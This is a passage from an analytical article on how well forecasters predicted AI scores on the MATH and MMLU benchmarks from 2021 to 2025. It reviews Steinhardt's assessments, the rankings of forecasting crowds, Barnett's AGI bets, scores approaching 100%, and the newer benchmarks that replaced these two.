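| Larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More general training text | not listed | 2 |

His estimates add up to 18 points, which he gave as the total gain, but the record had risen by 19.3 points.

The total was close to his median forecast for a serious attempt, which was a gain of 21 points. The individual estimates are much less certain. He got the 8 points for chain-of-thought largely by subtracting his guesses for the other factors from the total. He attributed those 8 points to training the model on its own correct solutions, which Lightman and colleagues had done only to teach it a format. Another team had raised a model's score on GSM8K from 74% to 82% with a similar technique, which gave him some support. But Lightman and colleagues did not report their model's MATH score without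 that step, and nobody outside OpenAI could check the 5 points for GPT-4's size.

Steinhardt found two faults in his reasoning. He had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more text, which would help. He had also assumed that a new system would keep all of Minerva's advantages, when it could be worse in some respects and better in others. GPT-4 had far less extra training on mathematics than Minerva, but Lightman and colleagues had filtered their text more strictly, so even the one-point loss is a guess.

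On MMLU, Steinhardt had correctly predicted that the gains would come from general improvements in language models. He had also expected some help from chain-of-thought prompting and had given a 20% chance to systems that look up information, but GPT-4's record score used neither. He counted the chain-of-thought prediction as a near miss, since the technique was public and had worked on other benchmarks. He thought several known methods could have raised GPT-4's score further. His forecast had allowed for such gains, but the question counted only published results, and nobody had published any using those methods.

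### Ranking the forecasters

Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd first, just ahead of himself. He put the AI experts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) third, the superforecasters from the same tournament fourth, and the Hypermind crowd last. In the XPT, which Ezra Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, the experts and superforecasters made forecasts about AI and other global risks and tried to persuade each other.

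The XPT asked about MATH and MMLU scores in 2024 and 2030, not June 2023, so Steinhardt had to judge its participants before their questions resolved. He looked at whether existing scores or current trends already made a forecast look bad, and then used the Metaculus crowd's forecast for 2024 as a stand-in for the truth. That forecast was from August 2023, so it drew on almost a year of results that the XPT participants didn't have.

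He took the score that each XPT group had given only a 5% chance of being exceeded, and checked what chance the Metaculus crowd gave of exceeding it. The crowd gave about a 25% chance on MATH and 50% on MMLU for the superforecasters' thresholds, and about 15% and 30% for the AI experts'. Both groups seemed too confident that scores would stay low, the superforecasters more so, even though the experts had given narrower ranges.

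Steinhardt also criticized the superforecasters' first forecasts. In the opening stage, around July 2022, they had given only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50.3%. He thought they had missed the news, but acknowledged that they might have run out of time. The experts may have done better on this question simply because they had heard about Minerva. By the final stage, around October, at least one participant cited the 12.7% forecast and the 50.3% result as a warning not to underestimate progress.

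This part of the ranking is partly circular, because Steinhardt used one group of forecasters to judge the others and then ranked that group first. He trusted the group because of its good record in 2023, which consisted of the same two questions.

The top forecasters were also not independent of each other. Steinhardt moved his MATH median most of the way to the Metaculus crowd's before he published it, and he checked that his MMLU forecast agreed with theirs. Both did well, so this was closer to one independent success than to two.

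Two questions are too few to establish that a forecaster is well calibrated. If the questions are independent, a forecaster whose 90% intervals contain 90% of results will capture both results about 81% of the time, and an overconfident one whose intervals contain only 60% of results will do so 36% of the time. These questions were not independent, because both results depended on GPT-4. Steinhardt acknowledged that he had only two data points and thought his published reasoning made up for some of this. It does to some extent, although his reasoning on MMLU contained a mistake that happened to help him.

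The evidence against the Hypermind crowd is stronger, because the MMLU result was far outside the crowd's forecast distribution, not just its 90% interval. The crowd had also missed on MMLU the year before.

The Metaculus crowd's lead looks less secure on other measures. Metaculus scores its crowd over the whole life of a question against a baseline forecast that treats all results as equally likely and would earn zero. The crowd earned 7.1 for MATH in 2023 and 49.4 for MMLU, according to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* and its counterpart for MATH. The crowd's last MMLU forecast gave at least a 25% chance to a score below 85.6%, even though GPT-4's 86.4% was already public and a record can't fall.

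Open Philanthropy has published an analysis of a larger set of Metaculus forecasts about AI. When the questions closed, the crowd's average score was 0.70 on a logarithmic scale that rewards putting a high probability close to the result. The average for all of the platform's resolved questions with numerical answers was 2.17. The crowd was clearly less accurate on the AI questions than on numerical questions overall, though the AI questions may have been harder.

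## June 2024 and June 2025: the last two dates

In 2021, the crowd's median forecasts for MATH were 31% for June 2024 and 52% for June 2025. Minerva passed the first in June 2022 and OpenAI's GPT-4 system passed the second in May 2023, each about two years early. Because a record can't fall, both forecasts were then certain to be too low, and only the size of the error was still unknown.

The MATH forecasts were about 60 points too low for June 2024 and at least 43 points too low for June 2025. Nobody seems to have issued an official result for either date, so these figures come from applying the contest's published rules to the scores that laboratories reported.

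### The missing rulings

Steinhardt ended *AI Forecasting Two Years In* by looking forward to the following year's results, but he does not seem to have published a third review. Hypermind does not seem to have announced results for 2024 or 2025 either.

Metaculus closed its version of the MATH question on 29 June 2025 and scheduled the resolution for 29 August, but in October it still listed the question as awaiting resolution. The only resolutions it shows are for 2023. In March 2025, Metaculus showed an unlabelled 91.1 beside the question. This number may just have been the crowd's forecast for one of the dates.

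In most cases the rules are clear enough to apply without a judge. Scores obtained with majority voting count, since the official MATH results for 2022 and 2023 both depended on it.

### MATH in June 2024

General-purpose models that wrote one solution per problem still scored well below 90%. Google's report *Gemini* (2023) gives 53.2% for Gemini Ultra, then the company's largest model, and 52.9% for GPT-4. By June 2024, according to Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*, the company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 71.1% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 76.6%.

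The record came from a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google had specialised for mathematics and described in May 2024. It scored 80.6% with one solution per problem. When the system selected one answer from 256 solutions, it scored 91.1%, as the technology site Wccftech reported in *Google’s Special Secret A.I. Model Is Likely To Beat You*. The olympiad gold medallist scored about the same in 2021, at 90%.

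Choosing among many attempts was again a large part of the result. It added 10.5 points here, compared with almost 17 for Minerva.

The 91.1% should count as long as Google kept the test problems out of the model's training. Outsiders could not check this, but they could not check it for Minerva either.

Another candidate comes from *MACM* (April 2024), a paper on a method in which several copies of a language model work out the conditions in a problem before solving it. *MACM* reports that GPT-4 Turbo scores 87.92% on the entire MATH dataset with this method, 20 points more than without it.

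That score seems to come from a much smaller sample. The paper's seven subject scores all match whole numbers of correct answers out of about 50 problems. In geometry, for example, 62.74% is 32 out of 51. The seven subjects total 313 correct out of 356, or 87.92%. If this reconstruction from the percentages is right, the standard error is nearly two points, and the sample weights the subjects about equally, unlike the full test.

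The choice makes little difference to the contest, since 87.92% is below Google's 91.1%. The dispute over calculators and code also matters little for this date. GPT-4 scored only 84.3% with Code Interpreter, so Google's score would be the record under either reading unless a less well-known system scored higher with code.

### MMLU in June 2024

On MMLU, the answer depends more on how the laboratories ran the test. The table shows the main candidates, with GPT-4's official 2023 record for comparison. All the scores used prompts with five solved examples, except possibly the voting score, for which the number is uncertain.

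| Model | Answer only | Chain-of-thought | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 86.4% | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8% | 88.2% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.9% | – | 91.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.7% | 90.4% | – |

The highest score is Gemini 1.5 Pro's 91.7%, which the technology site The Decoder reported in *Gemini 1.5 Pro is now the most capable LLM on the market*. The MMLU rules don't exclude voting. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, Google released this version on 14 May 2024. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores were published just before the deadline, since Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) dates the addendum to 20 June.

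The record had therefore risen by 5.3 points in a year, but most of the gain came from the way the models answered. When models were given five examples and wrote out no reasoning, the best score had risen from 86.4% to 88.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the record holder, scored slightly lower than GPT-4. Part of the gain may just come from laboratories publishing results with methods they already knew in 2023.

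Steinhardt's text doesn't include the 2021 median forecasts for MMLU in 2024 and 2025. If the crowd expected scores to keep rising at the pace implied by its medians for the first two years, its forecasts would have been about 70% for 2024 and 76% for 2025. On that assumption, the 2024 forecast was about 22 points too low. That error is a little over a third of the one on MATH, but MMLU had much less room to rise.

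### June 2025 and the move to MATH-500

By June 2025, many laboratories had switched from the full MATH test to MATH-500, the 500 test problems that Lightman and colleagues had kept for testing in 2023. Running a smaller test takes less computation, especially for models that write thousands of words before they answer.

The best starting point for June 2025 is Barnett's older Metaculus question on the highest MATH score by the start of that year, which resolved at 94.8%. That score probably came from o1, since OpenAI reported the same score when it announced the model in September 2024. o1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *HARP*, a paper that introduced a harder set of math problems, notes that the o1 models' scores are for MATH-500.

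Scores kept rising after that. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported in January 2025 that its R1 model scored 97.3% on MATH-500. Late in the run of the contest's own question, the Metaculus crowd's median forecast was 97.2%, apparently for the June 2025 date, with the middle half of its probability between 94.7% and 98.8%.

Whether a score on MATH-500 can answer a question about MATH is a matter of judgement. Steinhardt accepted 69.6% for 2023, a score from these same 500 problems, and by that precedent later scores on them would count too.

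The sampling error is fairly small. At a score of 95%, the standard error on 500 problems is about one point, so a system that scores 95% on MATH-500 could easily score 94% or 96% on the full test. The difference between 94.8% and 97.3% is only about a dozen problems.

The models' training data poses a harder problem. Under the split that Lightman and colleagues used, a laboratory can train on the other 4,500 test problems and still report an honest score on MATH-500. But this would break the contest's rules, as Lightman and colleagues' verifier did. Laboratories rarely describe their training data in enough detail to show whether they did this. A strict judge could have rejected many of the 2025 scores, and the official record might then have stayed at 91.1%.

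The record for June 2025 was therefore at least 91.1%, or at least 94.8% if MATH-500 counts, as it seems it should. The crowd's forecast of 52% was far too low either way.

Other laboratories had moved to different tests. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which came out just after the deadline, uses the 2025 AIME, one of the competitions that MATH drew on, to show the company's progress in mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 17.5%. This gap was far wider than MATH could have shown, and the exam's problems were too recent to be in the older model's training data.

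This was awkward for a contest about published records, because models can improve without raising the record on a benchmark that laboratories have lost interest in. Few teams had tried MATH in the contest's first year, and by its last year the best teams might have stopped testing their models on it.

The best MMLU score in Epoch AI's listing was still 88% in May 2026, lower than the scores Google and Anthropic had reported two years earlier. The listing may use plainer prompts or lack MMLU scores for newer models. The MMLU record for the contest's June 2025 date was at least 91.7%, the record a year earlier.

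### How much one year of information helped

In July 2022, just after Minerva's result, the Metaculus crowd forecast scores for the same two dates. Its medians were much closer to the results than Hypermind's from eleven months earlier. The table uses the record scores worked out above.

| | Hypermind crowd, August 2021 | Metaculus crowd, July 2022 | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2024 | 31% | 83% | 91.1% |
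| MATH, June 2025 | 52% | 88% | at least 94.8%, counting MATH-500 |
| MMLU, June 2024 | about 70%, by extension | 88% | 91.7% |
| MMLU, June 2025 | about 76%, by extension | 93% | at least 91.7% |

For MATH in June 2024, the forecast error shrank from 60 points to 8. Knowing Minerva's score accounts for 19 points of that improvement, because a forecaster who expected no further progress would have said 50.3% rather than the crowd's earlier 31%. The other 33 points came from the forecasters' judgment that fast progress would continue.

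The two crowds were also different people, and Metaculus let its forecasters draw more flexible distributions. The extra year therefore doesn't explain the whole difference, although Minerva's result was by far the most important change.

On MMLU, the Metaculus medians were even more accurate. The 2024 forecast was 3.7 points below the record with voting and 0.7 points below the best score without written reasoning. The 2025 median of 93% was at most 1.3 points too high. Steinhardt had found the 2025 forecast especially interesting because it implied that one system would match specialists in a wide range of written exams.

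Steinhardt had also registered his own MATH forecast for 2024, with a median of 80.7% and a 95th percentile of 97.5%. The 91.1% result was well above his median but inside his 90% interval. XPT participants did worse. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI experts had given the 2024 outcomes a 21.4% chance on MATH and 25% on MMLU, while superforecasters had given them 9.3% and 7.2%. The institute reportedly used results of 87.8% on MATH and 88.7% on MMLU. Both are lower than Google's scores, which the two groups would presumably have considered even less likely.

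All the July 2022 forecasts for MATH were still too low, even though the forecasters had just seen the record jump by 43 points. The Metaculus crowd's median implied that the best system would get 17 problems in 100 wrong in June 2024, and it got about 9 wrong. For June 2025 the median implied 12 wrong, and the best system got at most 5 wrong, if MATH-500 counts. The crowd expected roughly twice as many mistakes as there were, which is easy to overlook in the table because a miss of 8 points looks small next to one of 60.

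### Why scores near 100% are hard to compare

Gains in percentage points understate progress as a score approaches its limit. The MATH record rose by 19.3 points between June 2022 and June 2023 and by 21.5 points in the following year, but the first rise removed 39% of the remaining errors and the second removed 71%. From June 2024 to June 2025, the record rose by only 3.7 points if one takes the 94.8% score, but this still removed 42% of the remaining errors. With DeepSeek's 97.3%, the rise was 6.2 points and removed 70%.

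Whether progress on MATH slowed down in the last year thus depends on the measure. Neither measure is clearly right, since the remaining problems are harder than average and mistakes in the answer key or the grading may make some impossible to get right. The difference of up to 5% between grading programs mattered little in 2022, but at a score of 95% it is as large as the gap to 100%.

Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, rechecked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of all the questions contain an error. The errors include wrong answer keys, unclear questions, and questions with more than one correct option. Error rates vary widely by subject, and 57% of the virology questions they checked had some fault.

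If a perfect candidate were marked wrong on every faulty question, she would score about 93.5%. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, because the answer key may still give the most sensible answer to an unclear question, and a candidate may guess the keyed answer by luck. A system that had memorised the wrong answers from the web could score above the limit without being any better at the subjects.

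The record MMLU score rose from GPT-4's 86.4% in 2023 to Gemini 1.5 Pro's 91.7% in 2024, which cut errors by 39%. But if faulty questions account for 6.5 errors in every 100 questions, GPT-4 made only about 7 avoidable errors per 100 and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 2, a drop of about three-quarters. On the same assumption, the highest meaningful score would be about 93.5%, close to the Metaculus crowd's median forecast of 93% for June 2025.

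Scores near the top of a test's range can also hide differences that show up on harder problems. By December 2024, developers had reported MATH scores of 86.5% for the standard Gemini 1.5 Pro and 77.9% for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. On *HARP*, which has six levels of difficulty, the two models scored 58.1% and 52.3%. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 78% of the problems on the easiest level and fewer than 10% on the hardest, where Flash had the same score.

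Similarly, on MATH's hardest level, Epoch AI lists the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro at 41% and GPT-4o at 51%. Ordinary models therefore still failed about half of the difficult problems, while Google's specialised model reached 91.1% on the whole test that same spring. By May 2026 the best score on the hardest level was 98%, so even those problems could no longer separate the leading systems.

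### What has replaced MATH and MMLU

Laboratories and forecasters have turned to harder tests and to practical tasks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of forecasts for 2025. The survey used tests of programming, cybersecurity and computer use, as well as FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The best FrontierMath score was 2.0% when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, although some forecasters had a good hint from an early score of 24% by OpenAI's o3 model.

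As of autumn 2026, Google DeepMind's page on Gemini 4 compares five models on a mathematics test called RiemannBench, with scores between 65.6% and 76.0%. These scores are low enough that the test can still distinguish between systems.

Some researchers have also stopped relying on final answers alone. The First Proof project gives AI systems unseen mathematical problems and holds them to the standards of professional mathematicians. The best model had scored 6 out of 10 as of June 2026, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026).

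## How researchers and commentators interpreted the miss

Nobody disputes that the 2021 forecasts for MATH were far too low, but people drew different conclusions from this. Some became more worried about AI, while others decided that MATH was easier than its reputation suggested. They also disagreed about whether forecasters underestimate AI in general or were just wrong about a few benchmarks.

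### First reactions

In his July 2022 review of the results, Steinhardt accepted that small prizes, an awkward entry form and a lack of skill might have made the forecasts worse. He still found the progress surprising, mainly because people who forecast under better conditions had also underestimated it. This is reasonable, but they had the same few published results to work from, chiefly the low scores of GPT-2 and GPT-3, so one unrepresentative set of experiments could have misled them all.

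He hoped for fewer surprises the following year, and for more work on AI safety so it could keep pace with capabilities. His group had just released Autocast, a benchmark for training AI systems to forecast events. Existing systems were much worse than people at this, but he pointed out that the same had been true of MATH a year earlier.

One LessWrong reader wrote that the post had made them feel worse about AI risk than any other on the forum that year, "perhaps for no particularly good reason". The reader was disturbed that Steinhardt, Lifland and Samotsvety had all given a tiny chance to something that then happened. That description is fair for Lifland's forecast, but Samotsvety had given about a one in four chance that the 2026 record would be above 50.3%, and Steinhardt had never stated a probability.

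Another reader asked whether one could make money by betting on even faster progress than prediction markets expected, since everyone was so bad at forecasting it. A bet that the June 2023 scores would exceed the Metaculus crowd's medians would have lost on MATH and won on MMLU. Metaculus forecasters had already made most of the correction this reader had in mind.

A reader who hoped the mathematics profession would last at least another decade was surprised that Metaculus forecasters had barely changed their estimate of when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone replied that the estimate had moved from ten years away to seven. Owain Evans suggested that forecasters should give wider distributions for benchmarks few teams had tried. This was the most useful response, because forecasters could apply it to new benchmarks without taking a view on AI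 as a whole.

A reader of Lifland's forecasting review argued to him that if AI forecasts kept missing in the same direction, people should expect human-level AI sooner as well. Lifland didn't want to change his mind too much over a few data points. He mentioned an earlier analysis of Metaculus questions about AI, which had found weak evidence that forecasters expected more progress than occurred. He considered MATH and MMLU more relevant than the average question in that analysis, but not by enough to outweigh it. Still, his median forecast for human-level AI had moved earlier, to about 2050, partly because of MATH.

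### Barnett's bet and the difficulty of MATH

Matthew Barnett had written the older Metaculus question about MATH. In April 2022, he and Besiroglu offered, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, to bet up to $1,000 against people who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be only a few years away. AGI roughly means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

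Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven milestones and offered two bets that no more than one would happen by a set deadline. Two milestones were scores on the contest's main benchmarks, above 90% on MATH without a calculator and above 80% in every one of MMLU's 57 subjects. Others included an olympiad gold medal and a robot that could reliably empty a dishwasher. The first bet offered even odds with a deadline of the start of 2026, and the second offered odds of 3 to 1 in their own favour with a deadline of the start of 2030. One person accepted each bet.

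After Minerva, Barnett wrote that he had changed his view significantly, but that he wanted to know how the model did on the hardest MATH problems before deciding how impressive it was. Soon afterwards he put his chances of winning at about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. Those are exactly the probabilities at which the two bets break even. On the 2030 bet, for example, he and Besiroglu stood to win $1,500 or lose $500:

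0.25 × $1,500 − 0.75 × $500 = 0

He had originally taken that bet because he thought it was profitable on average, even though he would probably lose it. By his own estimates, Minerva's results meant the bet was no longer profitable on average.

His median date for AGI, however, moved forward by only a few years. He had previously judged MATH's difficulty from what Hendrycks and colleagues wrote and from examples other people had picked. When he downloaded the dataset, he found many routine exercises, some of which the website Wolfram Alpha could solve. He later estimated that about 80% of the problems were routine. If so, a system that solves all the routine problems needs to solve only half of the rest to reach 90%. He also thought the old record of 6.9% was unsurprising for a model as small as GPT-2. He concluded that MATH was surprisingly easy, rather than that language models were surprisingly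 good at mathematics.

Evidence from a LessWrong discussion of Minerva partly supports this. One reader was puzzled that Minerva had raised the record on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, only from 74.5% to 78.5%. Another pointed out that PaLM with majority voting had set the earlier GSM8K record, while a GPT-2 model less than a hundredth of PaLM's size had set the earlier MATH record. A large laboratory had already made a serious attempt at GSM8K, but apparently none had at MATH.

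One of the people who had accepted Barnett's bet drew the opposite lesson from the fact that a GPT-2 model had set the old record. He argued that larger models must already have had much of the ability when the two men made the bet, and that better prompts and cleaner training text had only brought it out. He offered a second bet at the same odds, with something harder in place of MATH. Barnett declined, saying that he had been careless the first time and knew of no good replacement.

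Both explanations give too much weight to GPT-2's size, since the much larger GPT-3 and PaLM had also scored below 10% on MATH. PaLM needed weeks of further training on technical text to become Minerva, so it is a stretch to say this brought out an ability the model already had. That claim is more plausible for OpenAI's davinci-002, which came close to 20% with just a few solved examples in its prompt.

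Barnett's 80% is also one person's impression from reading the problems, and a routine exercise can still be hard for someone who has to do it by hand. The six students in the original test got more than a quarter of their problems wrong. But he was right to ask about the hardest problems, because ordinary language models still failed about half of those on MATH's top level in the spring of 2024.

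Barnett conceded both bets on 16 March 2023, days after OpenAI announced GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Neither waited for a system to reach the milestones. Barnett doubted, for instance, that GPT-4's 86.4% average on MMLU meant it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. A system apparently reached the MATH milestone in May 2024, when Google reported 91.1%, more than a year and a half before the 2026 deadline.

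A reader then told Barnett that he should accept the short timelines he had bet against. Barnett answered that it depended on what people meant by AGI. If it meant very high scores on college exams, his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years. If it meant a radical change in human life, his median had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He put this second date later because regulation or war could delay the effects of even very capable software. The contest's results bear directly on the first date, but they bear on the second only if high benchmark scores soon lead to large effects in the world. Barnett and his critics mostly disagreed about whether they would.

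### Did progress surprise the experts as well?

Steinhardt discussed the contest again in December 2022, in a talk at a workshop on AI and mathematics. In the abstract, he said he would cover what people should and should not conclude from the MATH result, and what it implied for predicting machine learning in general. The abstract does not include his conclusions, but he published some in his second review in 2023.

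In August 2023, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper used the contest as evidence in *Language models surprised us*, where they asked whether the rapid progress of language models had really surprised people, as press coverage of ChatGPT suggested. They concluded that it had surprised machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people. Cotra was a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, which had paid for the contest.

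Cotra and Piper first cited the contest's June 2022 results and Steinhardt's remark that he had expected even slower progress on MATH. They then cited surveys in which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, had asked machine-learning experts when AI would reach various milestones. In mid-2022 the experts expected AI to take years to be able to write an essay for a high-school history class, but ChatGPT could do this within months. Cotra and Piper also quoted well-known researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, who told a US Senate committee that the "giant leap" by systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others.

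The survey is Cotra and Piper's best evidence about experts, because the respondents gave their predicted dates in advance. The contest provides little evidence about experts, since Steinhardt was the only machine-learning researcher whose earlier expectations Cotra and Piper could find, and he had not given a number. The quotations show that some prominent people were surprised, but people who were not surprised would have had less reason to comment.

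Their own evidence also includes an exception, a 2016 survey in which the experts had been reasonably well calibrated. AI had since advanced faster than the experts expected in language and programming, but more slowly in games and robotics. This is more consistent with experts underestimating language models than with experts underestimating AI in general.

Cotra and Piper call the Hypermind participants superforecasters, which is misleading. Anyone could join the contest, nobody seems to have selected participants for past accuracy, and Lifland had said that he doesn't claim the title. They probably took the word from Steinhardt, who used it for the Hypermind group in 2023. A writer on LessWrong also used it in 2025, but changed it to "forecasters" after a reader complained about Hypermind's interface and poor pay.

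The word "superforecasters" matters because the XPT had a separate group of them. Cotra and Piper write that superforecasters "continued to underestimate benchmark progress" in that tournament, as if the same kind of people had been wrong both times. The XPT's superforecasters did underestimate the 2024 scores, but they were a more carefully chosen group, so their error is separate evidence.

The essay also claims that Minerva did much better on MATH than most people would. The six students' results cannot confirm this. Poland's national mathematics exam, on which Google's researchers also tested Minerva, provides better evidence. The 62-billion-parameter model scored 57%, which was the national average in 2021, and the largest model scored 65%. But this was the basic version of the exam, and Polish students who need mathematics for their degrees usually take a harder one as well.

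Steinhardt had meanwhile become more positive about experts. In his 2023 review, he ranked the XPT's AI experts above its superforecasters and was somewhat optimistic that experts could make good formal predictions with a little training and the right incentives. He acknowledged a selection effect, since experts who volunteer a forecast may be the ones most likely to be right.

He also noted that companies may raise scores with methods they never describe, and he recommended always leaving some probability for causes of progress the forecaster hasn't listed.

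The XPT's results support his view of experts only in part. The experts gave the 2024 scores a higher probability than the superforecasters did, but still a low one. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, over all the questions that had resolved, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both experts and superforecasters did far better than members of the public.

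Individual forecasters in the XPT also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur, or about things that change slowly. On MATH in 2021, the no-change rule would have predicted 6.9% for every year of the contest.

Sempere had described this problem in 2023. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance that it won't happen in ten years (0.98¹⁰). A forecaster who said 0% every year would then have a better record than one who correctly said 2%. Forecasters who learn from such records may come to rely too much on things staying the same, and this won't show in their scores until the first big jump.

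### Do forecasters underestimate AI in general?

If they did, the error should show up across many questions. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) looked for it in 111 questions Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Metaculus. The questions covered developments from six months to more than six years ahead, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023.

For each question, Prieto checked where the result fell in the crowd's final distribution. If a crowd is unbiased, results should land evenly across its percentiles, with about as many below the 20th as above the 80th. If they keep landing in the upper half, the crowd is underestimating progress. Steinhardt's two forecasts for June 2023 would look unremarkable on this test, while the June 2022 MATH result would fall at the extreme top of the Hypermind crowd's distribution.

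Prieto found no evidence of bias over the 69 questions as a whole. But when he separated them by subject, he found that the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. It had also been slightly too optimistic about economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but that could have been due to chance.

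This is the best evidence against a general rule that forecasters underestimate how fast AI will progress. It also suggests that the contest's errors on MATH and MMLU were part of a wider pattern for benchmarks. One difference is that the June 2022 MATH result came from a paper published just before the deadline, while Prieto did not think any of the biggest misses came from such a paper.

He was wary of reading too much into the other categories. Some questions used a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and are not used to train AI. The largest errors on computing came from a rise in graphics chip prices, which he attributed to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. If those causes were temporary, the crowd may not have a lasting tendency to overestimate progress in computing.

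Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, asked Prieto whether the bias on benchmarks might be a statistical accident too. Prieto replied that he was about 80% confident that the crowd had underestimated benchmarks so far. He did not expect this to continue automatically, because forecasters had probably learned from the experience, as he had.

Mühlbacher also objected to comparing the crowd's average score on these questions, 0.70, with its average on the whole site, 2.17. Many of the AI questions closed more than a year before their results were known, which was unusual for Metaculus and would make any forecaster look worse. The scores are in bits, so the crowd typically gave the actual result about 1.6 times as much probability as a flat distribution would have on the AI questions, and about 4.5 times as much on the whole site.

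Prieto mentions an analysis from July 2021, a month before the Hypermind contest opened, which is apparently the one Lifland had cited. It covered 64 resolved AI questions and found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected too much progress. Participants who looked up how earlier AI forecasts had turned out would have found, if anything, a reason to lower their own.

### Forecasts for later benchmarks

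The 2025 discussion on LessWrong was also about whether anyone could have forecast MATH by studying similar cases. The writer had set the crowd's forecast of 52% next to the 97.3% that models had since reached on MATH-500. He argued that a good forecast needs either an understanding of what drives progress or a set of comparable past cases, and that the arrival of superhuman AI has no such cases. The reader replied that benchmarks do have them. There are enough by now to estimate how long a new one takes to reach 50%, particularly if the forecaster knows the subject. (The writer also described MATH-500 as containing only the hardest problems. It is a random sample.)

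The survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed gives some support to the reader's view. The website AI Digest ran it at the start of that year, and 421 people forecast the best year-end scores on five benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 model raised some of the starting scores while the survey was open, so the table shows both the earlier and later scores where they differ.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
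|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very difficult mathematics | 2.0%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55.0%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |

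RE-Bench scores are scaled so that the code a system starts with gets 0 and human experts get 1. The RE-Bench result is slightly uncertain because it comes from a model tested on only five of the seven tasks.

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on OSWorld and Cybench. The worst of these misses, on Cybench, was still smaller than the contest's. Forecasters expected the Cybench score to rise by 27 points and it rose by 47, or 1.7 times as much. In the contest's forecasts for June 2022, the ratio of actual to expected rise was 2.3 on MMLU and more than 7 on MATH.

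This is probably because the survey's forecasters had much more evidence. By then, many laboratories were competing on these benchmarks and scores had been rising quickly, whereas MATH in 2021 had a handful of low scores and no visible trend. The time span can't explain it, because the survey looked about a year ahead, which is slightly further than the contest's forecasts for June 2022, though much less far than its forecasts for 2025.

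The participants were also very different. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and the social network X. Almost three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of these had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were about as accurate as those who expected this later, although their views might have led them to overestimate progress.

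Epoch AI suspects that some respondents did not extend the existing trend in Cybench scores, and that others thought laboratories would hesitate to publish high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. Like the contest's participants, the respondents had to predict both what AI models could do and what companies would announce.

The survey respondents' forecasts about the wider world were less accurate, and the errors were not in the direction Prieto's analysis would suggest. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI estimates that typical growth assumptions applied to the right figure would still have given only about $19 billion. The respondents also overestimated public worry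 about AI, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

Cotra, who had warned of further surprises since 2023, came third in this survey, ahead of more than 400 other forecasters. In mid-January 2026 she made new predictions for the year, including one for the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete half the time. But by early March, she writes in *hurtling through 2026*, that forecast already seemed clearly too conservative.
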